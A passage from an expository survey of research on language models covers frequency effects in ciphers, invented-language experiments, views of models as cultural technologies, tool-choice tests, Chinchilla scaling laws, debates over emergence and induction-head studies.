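where y(i) is the log-ratio for string i, m is the number of strings, σ² is the amount of noise, and τ is how strongly they assume at the outset that the model has no preference. With many strings, this is nearly the plain average. If a model always gives one shift four times the probability of the reference shift, every log-ratio is 1.39. With 100 strings and τσ² equal to 1, the estimate is 1.37.

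The method correctly identified a known preference in artificial data. Cheng and colleagues then applied it to three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. All three clearly preferred some shifts to others, but each had a different pattern of preferences.

The frequency of each shift online doesn't easily explain this mismatch in preferences by itself, because models from Google and Meta learn from much of the same public web text. Differences in how the developers selected their text might explain it, and so might later training or the way each model splits random letters into tokens. To find out, researchers would have to count how often each shift occurs in a model's training text and compare the counts with its preferences.

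### Matching difficulty and tracing documents

A researcher who treats a model as a parrot asks what it learned to predict and from what text, then works out where that should cause mistakes. McCoy and colleagues recommend starting from the model's training instead of from a list of human abilities, because tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people don't have. Nobody would think to check whether a child counts 30 objects more reliably than 29, but GPT-4 made a mistake when the right answer was 29, a number that is much less common in writing than 30.

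She then needs two tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty. One of McCoy and colleagues' pairs consists of two linear functions. The first multiplies a number by 9/5 and adds 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on the internet. GPT-4 did worse on the second, which needs the same two operations but has no common use.

It is hard to find common and rare shifts that are equally difficult. A shift of 13 is easier than a shift of 12 in one way, because a model that moves the letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer with 13. The common shifts of 1 and 3 don't have this advantage, but they require less counting than 12. A shift of 2 is a useful comparison for 3, because it requires less counting and moving the letters in the wrong direction also gives a wrong answer. If a model does better with 3, the most likely reason is that it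 is more familiar with that shift.

Finally, she can look for the documents behind a particular output, which researchers call training-data attribution. In principle, she would remove one document, train the model again and measure

influence = loss without the document − loss with it.

Suppose a model gives a phrase a probability of 0.10, but only 0.08 if it is trained without a certain web page. The loss rises from 2.30 to 2.53, so the page has an influence of about 0.22. Retraining a large model for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the influence from whether training on the document and training on the output would push the network's weights in the same direction.

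A simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's output. This detects copying, but not a paraphrase or a method the model learned from thousands of pages. It also requires access to that text, which most leading developers keep secret.

### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) at the University of Vermont report an experiment meant to refute the parrot view. They made up rules for strange languages and described them to models in English, without giving examples of correct output. They chose rules that make the right answer look like very improbable text, so a model that relied only on which words and letters usually occur together should get it wrong.

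They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a base version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without a reasoning trace. Each produced 50 answers for every rule. The experiment targeted what Zimmerman and colleagues call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, can explain everything a model does.

The first set of rules used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the models wrote an ordinary story. In another, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. In a third, the prompt described these pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median story, after the researchers removed text that was not part of the story.

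| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The models used the pairs mainly when instructed to. If they had simply repeated unusual letters from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. The small increase in the middle column suggests that seeing the pairs had some effect on its own.

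In the second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", next to each main verb. Verbs that occur close together in English tend to be related in meaning. When the rule explicitly required the added verb to be unrelated to the main verb, every model chose less closely related pairs.

The third set was the hardest. The models had to translate between two invented languages while following about 15 rules. In the first language, for example, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies an ending changes the tense. Another version used mostly digits and punctuation, and its correct answer contained none of the characters in the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes translated perfectly. Its median score on the version with digits was 0.65,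 where 1 means that an answer contains the same short runs of characters as the correct one. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had seen the tasks before. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, which appeared a few times in unrelated contexts. They also tested a program that continues a text by finding its longest match in these collections. It began the translation correctly for one of 12 prompts, and only under a lenient definition of success. These checks make copying unlikely, but the researchers could not search the private training text of models such as GPT-4o.

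The perfect translations are the strongest evidence, because even one is hard to produce by accident. The comparison for the easier translation task is weaker. Every model's answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, but the answers of a model that copied the endings and got every tense wrong would be too. Those answers would be a better control.

Llama matters most to the argument because it is a base model, but it also performed worst. In its typical story in the new language, only 0.04 per cent of letter pairs were rare, which was not reliably more than when the prompt just listed the rare pairs. It responded to the rule about unrelated verbs. But most of the clear evidence comes from models with post-training, so the study is better evidence about assistants than about what next-word prediction achieves alone.

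The study is a preprint that covers about half of the planned rules. Its five sets of results come from only four networks, since Qwen3 appears twice. This evidence is enough to show that some models can follow such rules, but not to explain why some did better than others.

Zimmerman and colleagues see their results as compatible with McCoy's. The models did worst when the rules made them use familiar symbols in unfamiliar ways, as one would expect from a frequency effect. A model can follow a new rule and still tend to favour common text.

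### Bender's view and the limits of a training objective

Bender still holds this view. Her 2026 encyclopedia article compares today's chatbots to the 1966 program ELIZA, which turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender accepts that language models are more complex, but says that they too only manipulate the form of language. To understand any text, people have to imagine what its author was trying to convey, and with a chatbot they end up "imagining a mind that isn't there". In June 2026, she and Nanna Inie wrote in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 about how to discuss AI without humanising it.

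She applies this to claims that models reason. She argues that developers infer a general ability from a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the system gets the right answers. Another explanation is that the system models which words tend to follow which, and people interpret the result as reasoning.

Her demand for a theory is reasonable, as Clever Hans shows. But she also has to specify which patterns of words her own explanation allows. Zimmerman and colleagues concede that if patterns count no matter how abstract they are, everything a model does is pattern matching. The parrot view would then fit any success, including a perfect translation between two invented languages, and so would be untestable. If only surface patterns count, the perfect translations are evidence against the view.

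The main reply to Bender is that a training objective does not determine what a network learns in order to meet it. McCoy and colleagues compare models to the human body, whose basic plan evolved for walking on four legs. That origin helps explain back pain, but it doesn't stop people from walking upright. Lin adds that next-token prediction describes how developers train a base model but does not fully describe the finished system, which also reflects post-training.

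Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, give a mathematical version of the reply. McCoy is one of the authors, so he evidently sees no conflict between it and his work on ciphers. Suppose a system has to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the probability of another head is

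(h + 1) / (n + 2).

After seven heads in ten flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 8/12, or about 0.67, if every possible bias was equally likely at the start. A system that predicts this well for every sequence must track something equivalent to the coin's apparent bias, although the sequence contains only heads and tails. Zhang and colleagues show that the activations with which a next-word model summarises a text correspond to information of this kind, and used probes to look for it. Studies that trace single computations inside a model offer further evidence that networks compute information their input does not state.

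Bender could answer that the octopus might likewise work out that the islanders were discussing the weather and still not know what rain is. That is a good answer to the question of whether words have meaning for the system. But it does not show that a system trained to predict words can learn only which words go together, because the best way to predict a text is often to work out what produced it.

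## Tool-choice problems: the model as a cultural technology

Researchers who call language models cultural technologies study how the models connect the people who wrote the training text with the people who read the answers. The words mean something to both groups, whatever they mean to the model. These researchers compare models with print, libraries and internet search, which also let people use what others have recorded.

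### Markets, bureaucracies and job applications

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in Science. A political scientist, a developmental psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist wrote the paper. Their argument starts with people, who perceive a changing world, act on it, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies such as writing pass on what people learn in this way.

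Social technologies such as markets and bureaucracies condense information. A buyer can learn from the price that copper is scarce without learning which mine has flooded. These summaries leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

Farrell and colleagues think that large models both summarise more text than anyone could read and let people rework that text, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's personality is a device for passing on information, like Peter Rabbit or any other character in a story.

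They argue that calling models agents misdirects research toward machines that might one day outthink us and away from questions social scientists know how to study, such as who profits from a new technology and whether it makes culture more uniform. They say it also hides the need for new institutions. Print eventually led to editors, peer review and libel law, but only because people worked to establish them.

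These questions would still matter if models had minds, because models with minds could also put writers out of work. The argument about what to study is therefore stronger than the argument about what models are, and a researcher can accept one without the other.

### Sampling from the written record

Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives the statistical basis for treating a language model as a cultural technology. A language model is a probability model of sequences of symbols. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the training text as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average loss. A prompt sets a condition, and the answer is a sample from the model's estimate of what usually follows such a prompt.

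Most prompts never occur in the training text, so the model has to borrow from similar ones. Statisticians call this smoothing. In a much simplified version,

p(word | new context) = Σ w(i) × p(word | context i),

where the weights w(i) add up to 1 and are larger for more similar contexts. Suppose no text contains the words "The violin maker sharpened her". After "The carpenter sharpened her", the next word is "chisel" 60 per cent of the time, and after "The student sharpened her" it never is. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the model gives "chisel" a probability of 0.48. This is a sensible guess, but it ignores any difference between a violin maker's tools and a carpenter's. Smoothing is what lets models answer new prompts, and it is also one reason why they lose detail.

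Shalizi concludes that models have no beliefs, desires or goals. In his view, telling a model to be an agent only changes the text it conditions on, so it produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent. His conclusion does not follow from the statistics alone, because a system may have to track what produced a sequence to predict it well, as the coin example showed. Shalizi also notes that training on human ratings targets a different distribution from the training text's, so his description fits base models better than assistants.

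He illustrates the overlap between social organisations and computers with an early AI program, the Logic Theorist. In January 1956, while its inventors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were still waiting for their computer, Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students and gave each of them a card with one part of the program. By following the cards, the group proved theorems in logic. Understanding how they did it would have required studying the whole arrangement. Researchers who treat a model as a cultural technology likewise study it together with its users.

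### Drawing a circle without a compass

If models mainly pass on what people have recorded, they should be better at imitation (reproducing familiar associations) than at innovation (finding new uses and causes). Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023).

Children, adults and models were given a goal, such as drawing a circle, without the usual tool, a compass. For the circle, the other objects were a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is no help in drawing a circle, while the bottom of the teapot can be traced. In the innovation task, participants chose the object they would use to draw the circle. In the imitation task, they chose the object that goes best with a compass.

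Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado summarise the scores in *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025). On the imitation task, people scored 84.9 per cent and GPT-4 83.3 per cent. On the innovation task, adults scored 95.7 per cent, children 85.2, GPT-4 75.9 and GPT-3.5 58.9. Yiu and her co-authors concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

The difference between the imitation and innovation scores supports the argument better than the scores do on their own. GPT-4 did about 7 points worse on innovation than on imitation, while people did at least as well. But the scores rule out a simple version of the argument. A model that only followed associations would have picked the ruler and scored close to zero on innovation, well below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Gjerde and colleagues add that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults,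 and nobody concludes from the gap between children and adults that children can't innovate.

### Newer tests of tool choice

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with four options, two of which were associated with the missing tool. In their second experiment, they gave the problems to 296 people and several models. Some participants chose from nine options, and others saw pictures of the objects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

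| | Four options | Nine options | Four options, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, asked to assess each object first | 86.0 | Not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | Not tested |

GPT-4o did not differ significantly from people when the four options were given in words and it assessed each object first. Gjerde and colleagues counted each run of a model as a participant, which they acknowledge is not strictly accurate. They also used only 20 problems, and a different 20 might have favoured people or GPT-4o by a few points.

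In one problem, the right tool for carrying water without a glass was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 explained that the cap keeps water out but failed to infer that it could also keep water in, and chose it in only one of ten attempts. GPT-4o chose it every time. Neither model identified a ruler as a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes, though 80 per cent of people did. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that without ever handling a cucumber, it may be hard to learn how little sharpness is needed to cut one.

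The newest of these models date from 2024. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2, on a harder task. The models had to name both an object and the part of it that would do the job, such as the tip of a key for opening a sealed box. Across about 14,000 problems, the ten models chose the intended object 51 per cent of the time on average, but both the intended object and part only 19 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 52 and 18 per cent. The models did better when the intended use was common, as they did with common ciphers.

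The 19 per cent figure probably understates what the models can do. GPT-5.2 generated the problems itself, working backwards from a use it had already listed, and then failed to find its own answer four times out of five. Some problems may well have several good solutions, although Qian and colleagues used a language model to remove problems with a better or equally plausible alternative. Their main results also include no human scores, so we can't tell from them whether people would do better.

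Tool choice is therefore no longer good evidence that models can only imitate. It was never an ideal test of innovation, because people have already written that teapots are round and swimming caps are waterproof, and the model only has to combine these facts. Gopnik's larger claim is that children experiment to find out things nobody has told them. To test whether a model can do this, researchers need objects whose behaviour nobody has described and a model that can experiment with them.

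### What gets through, who uses it and what it means

Researchers who take the cultural view can compare what goes into a model with what comes out. For example, a researcher could give a model 100 medical reports, ten of which mention a rare side effect, and count how often the side effect appears in its summaries. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare or new. McCoy's cipher tests rest on a similar expectation, but the purpose here is to find what readers never learn because the model leaves it out.

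Another method is to study the users, whether people, newspapers or government offices. The natural experiment compares those who have access to a model with those who do not. Farrell and colleagues, for example, predict that power will shift towards those who can make full use of the models, and away from the people who provide the data and the people the models are used on.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) add a method from the humanities in *Computational Hermeneutics*. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. They call models "context machines" because a model uses its context to work out what should come next, and they argue that the meaning of its output also depends on context. Different communities can reasonably interpret the same text differently, and some texts, such as poems, would be worse without their ambiguity. A benchmark with one right answer per question doesn't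 account for these differences in interpretation or for the value of ambiguity.

Kommers and colleagues recommend that evaluations run over several rounds, involve people as well as machines, and measure the cultural context along with the output. For a eulogy, this might mean recording who died and which customs the family follows, asking the mourners what they think of a draft, and asking them again after it is revised. The approach suits eulogies better than arithmetic, and they accept that standard benchmarks work for well-defined tasks. However, if every evaluation depends on its setting, it is harder to tell whether a new model is better than an older one.

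### Better stories that resemble one another

Farrell and colleagues worry that models will make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser measured such an effect in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote without help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five.

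Readers rated stories by writers who could get five ideas from GPT-4 about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than stories written without help. But stories by writers with access to GPT-4's ideas were also about a tenth more similar to one another. A test that scored one story at a time would have found the higher ratings but missed the loss of variety across the collection.

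As with simulated survey samples, the answers were less varied, but here they came from real people. The experiment used one model and one short task, so it cannot show how much variety a whole literature would lose. All the ideas came from GPT-4, so writers who used several different models might have kept more variety. Farrell and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which models with different perspectives debate and combine their ideas.

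### Four versions of the view

People who call models cultural technologies disagree about what culture is. Farrell's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* distinguishes four positions and warns that he holds one of them, which he calls Gopnikism. Gopnikists think of culture mainly as a store of useful information about the world that people discovered by experiment. They therefore see a model's lack of contact with the world as a serious limit and ask how faithfully it transmits what people found out.

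Interactionists, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, put more weight on the people who receive the information. Stories and beliefs last when they suit the way human minds work. Some interactionists expect people to see through AI misinformation, because people are good at finding faults in what others tell them. Others fear that people will believe it, because a model's mistakes often come from producing what sounds most likely, and may seem more plausible than the truth.

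Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby, who wrote *Language Machines*, consider language a system whose most important properties depend neither on the world nor on anyone's intentions. On their view, a model that has dealt only with text is at no disadvantage, and its output is culture in its own right. Shanahan holds the fourth position, that a model contains a whole culture's stock of characters and can play any of them.

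The four positions can lead to different studies of the same output. If a chatbot invents a historical quotation, a Gopnikist would ask what information was lost, an interactionist why readers believed it, a structuralist what it shows about how such quotations are put together, and Shanahan which character was speaking. Farrell deliberately doesn't say which position is right, and is more interested in which questions each one is useful for.

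### Agents that work for hours

The comparison with a library fits a chatbot answering a question better than an agent working alone for hours. Qian and colleagues note that models can now complete tasks involving hundreds of actions. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else. An agent searching for a mathematical proof while other software checks each step may produce a theorem that no one had written down, which a library catalogue can't do.

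Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent. In March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be far from it and denied that making models larger would change this. Their comparison with bureaucracies answers the objection better than their comparison with libraries. A tax office gathers information, corrects its mistakes and reaches decisions that no single official planned. It does this for decades, yet nobody thinks it has a mind. Acting purposefully for a long time is therefore not enough to make something a mind. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a coding agent running overnight has no people inside it to perceive and judge, as a tax office does.

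Training on results also weakens the claim that a model's knowledge is only compressed human text. Kim and colleagues, for example, rewarded a small model for solving number puzzles, and it learned from the outcomes of its own attempts. Gopnikists can reply that arithmetic has fixed rules and that the physical world, where children do their experiments, is much less tidy.

Summerfield thinks "mind" is the better word, because models pass his duck test. Interactionists can explain why the test might mislead people. The anthropologist Scott Atran argues that people evolved to detect agents quickly, because missing a predator is dangerous, and that they therefore see faces in clouds and gods behind the weather. Fluent speech should set off the same reaction whether or not there is a mind behind it. This is a good reason to distrust impressions from a conversation, but not the results of controlled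 tests.

Farrell and colleagues list things that intelligent agents can do, and researchers could test language models for these abilities. In the inspection game and rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its moves to its opponents, which is some evidence that a model can revise its expectations as it learns more. Neither game gave it a chance to set itself a new goal, because the experimenters had already told it what to maximise.

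## Loss curves and sudden changes in training: the model as a physical system

Researchers who treat a language model as a physical system vary the scale of training and look for regularities in what they measure, much as Robert Boyle compressed air and recorded its volume. They do not ask whether the model can set itself a goal, or what it passes on from its training text.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neural networks suit this approach unusually well. Scientists often have to infer a system's equations from observation, but the people who train a network choose its equations and can record every weight at every step. Networks are still hard to study because their billions of weights affect one another. Physicists study a gas by measuring its pressure and temperature rather than tracking each molecule, and Simon and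 colleagues likewise recommend measuring averages over many weights and tokens, though they warn that most such averages follow no simple law.

### A formula for the loss

The best-known regularity is the scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

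L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token at the end of training.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
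- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The larger the exponent a or b, the faster that part of the loss shrinks.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

At that loss, the model typically gives the true next token a probability of about 0.14.

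Developers use the formula to decide how to use a fixed amount of computing power, which is roughly proportional to N × D. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their models about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should instead increase both by a factor of about 3.2. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Kaplan's team made a mistake by extrapolating from the early part of training runs.

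DeepMind tested the new recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the weights and four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of a large set of exam questions correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Bowman (2023) reports in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that OpenAI accurately forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of the resources GPT-4 needed.

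### An error in the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that DeepMind's fit had implausibly small margins of error. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Members of the DeepMind team confirmed the main cause of the mistake. Their software had averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them up, so it stopped searching too early. Rounding had also made the published constants less accurate.

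| For Chinchilla | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per weight | About 70 | About 20 |

The totals are almost the same, but the corrected fit attributes less than half as much loss to limited text. This changes the advice to developers. With a fixed budget, a model that is 1 per cent larger has to learn from about 1 per cent less text. The best division is the one at which the gain from size equals the loss from having less text, or

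a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, which would mean DeepMind should have used a smaller model and more text. The corrected constants give about 0.028 on both sides, so Chinchilla was close to the best choice, as two other methods in DeepMind's paper had already indicated. A formula can therefore predict the total loss well but still be wrong about how much of it depends on model size and how much on the amount of text.

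The two exponents in the corrected fit are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that when exponents are this close, the best number of tokens per weight hardly changes as budgets grow. But the figure of 20 tokens per weight only minimises the loss for a given training budget. Many developers train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. The formula is less reliable for such long training. In the experiments in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), models kept improving during extremely long training, but more slowly than the formula predicted.

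### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Test scores do not always improve as smoothly as the loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones, and called them emergent because extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

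Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the share of correct answers is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Share of ten-token answers that are entirely correct |
|---|---|
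| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. If an answer counts only when all ten of its parts are correct, a model whose accuracy on each part rises from 0.50 to 0.80 seems to learn almost nothing, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts its score from 0.35 to 0.90. Kosinski's scoring of false-belief tasks was also all-or-nothing and had the same effect.

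The addition scores fit this explanation. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the three models got about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. That is a gain of 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and 44 between the last two, so digit accuracy improved slightly more slowly over the range where the original scores seemed to leap. But the results include no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so they cannot rule out a sudden change in that range. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether smoother scores remove every jump.

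Schaeffer's argument explains why a jump in a score need not mean a sudden change inside the network. The jump still matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is of no use to an accountant. The argument also works best when researchers already know what to measure, because a smoother score doesn't help them predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Bowman reports that OpenAI seems to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples. Researchers found only months after its wide release that it could write out its reasoning and do better as a result.

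### What "emergence" should mean

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides use the word "emergence" too loosely. Most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate it with an ability that appears abruptly. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without knowing where any molecule is. Such a property can appear gradually. Suddenness also isn't enough for emergence, since nobody calls a computer program emergent just because it did nothing useful until its author added the last line.

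They also object to comparing an abrupt rise in a test score with water freezing. A physicist who freezes water varies one simple quantity, temperature, and the order in the ice comes from interactions between identical molecules. Someone who scales up a language model adds weights and text, and the text is already highly ordered. Training may therefore have put the new ability into the model, as a programmer puts an ability into software. To show that the ability is emergent, a researcher has to look inside the network for a new and simpler organisation that produces it.

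One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, a much simpler summary of the game than the list of moves. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

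Their definition is useful because it separates a surprise for the researcher from a change in the network, but outsiders cannot apply it to models whose developers keep the weights secret. And a company worried about a dangerous ability needs to know whether it might appear suddenly, whatever that is called.

Krakauer and colleagues go further and distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but intelligence, in their view, means doing more with less, as when a physicist applies the same inverse-square law to gravity, electricity and sound. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models. Judging models by that standard involves comparing them with human thinkers, which a purely physical study avoids.

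Ari Holtzman and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2023 that the study of language models become a complex-systems science. Benchmarks measure whether a model completes a task, but not what it does to complete it. Holtzman and colleagues wanted researchers to identify general behaviours that explain success across many tasks, and then look for the mechanisms behind them. Copying a sequence from earlier in the text is one such behaviour, and researchers have found parts of the network that carry it out.

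### Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If token B directly followed token A earlier in a text, these heads make B more likely to come next when A appears again. For example, a model may read the name "Dursley" as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The second time it reaches "Durs" in a story, an induction head raises the probability of "ley".

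This takes two heads in different layers:

1. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "ley" now carries the information that it followed "Durs".
2. When "Durs" appears again, the second head, the induction head, searches for an earlier token that followed "Durs".
3. It finds "ley" and raises that token's score.

The procedure works for any A and B, even random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it is not a memorised list of word pairs. Olsson and colleagues used this to identify induction heads. They gave models random sequences twice and checked which heads attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time.

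They then followed 34 models through training. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the true 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the true 50th.

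Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump where the loss briefly fell faster. The models became better at completing repeated names but worse when a name changed. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", for instance, a model was worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues recognised that induction heads and the abrupt improvement in in-context learning might have a common cause. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other abilities possible at the same time. They therefore carried out two experiments. In the first, they changed the models' design so that each head could match on the previous token as well as the current one. One-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads and had shown no abrupt improvement, now showed it too, and larger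 models showed it earlier than before. In the second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure.

For large models, they had only correlations, and they described their case as circumstantial.

### Whether other in-context learning depends on the bump

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is more specific than a lower loss later in a text. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

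In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these activations to a model that has seen no examples often enables it to do the task. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of each type from 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. When removing one type, they spared the leading heads of the other, because some heads do a little of both jobs. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

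Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Both measures were said to track in-context learning, but they had captured different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, so learning to copy might still be a necessary stage in training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two models from scratch, each with a billion weights. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed the same pair of tokens earlier. These tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the training text.

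The second model was 66 per cent less accurate at repeating random sequences and had fewer and weaker induction heads. Its loss curve showed no sudden drop. Yet on 34 tasks that require new answers, it scored 19.5 per cent on average, compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the second model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1.

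They also trained a third model for a shorter time, ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. It learned to copy almost as well as the ordinary model, so the second model's weaker copying came from the missing practice at copying rather than the smaller amount of training. Their main results come from one training run of each kind, though a comparison of larger models showed a similar pattern. The second model still had some induction heads, so the experiment does not show that a model could do without them entirely.

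The causal evidence is now strong for copying but weak for the broader claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads from two small models reduced their predictions of artificial repeating sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Copying also depends on other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that switching off the other main component of the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much damage as switching off the leading induction head.

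### Towards a theory of training

Simon and colleagues hope to develop a theory, which they call "learning mechanics", that explains such regularities from first principles. Their evidence that this is possible includes simplified networks whose training they can calculate exactly.

The simplest case shows how smooth training can produce a sudden change. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the right answer is to multiply by s. Let u be the product of the two weights. If they start out equal and training moves them in very small steps, then

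du/dt = 2u(s − u).

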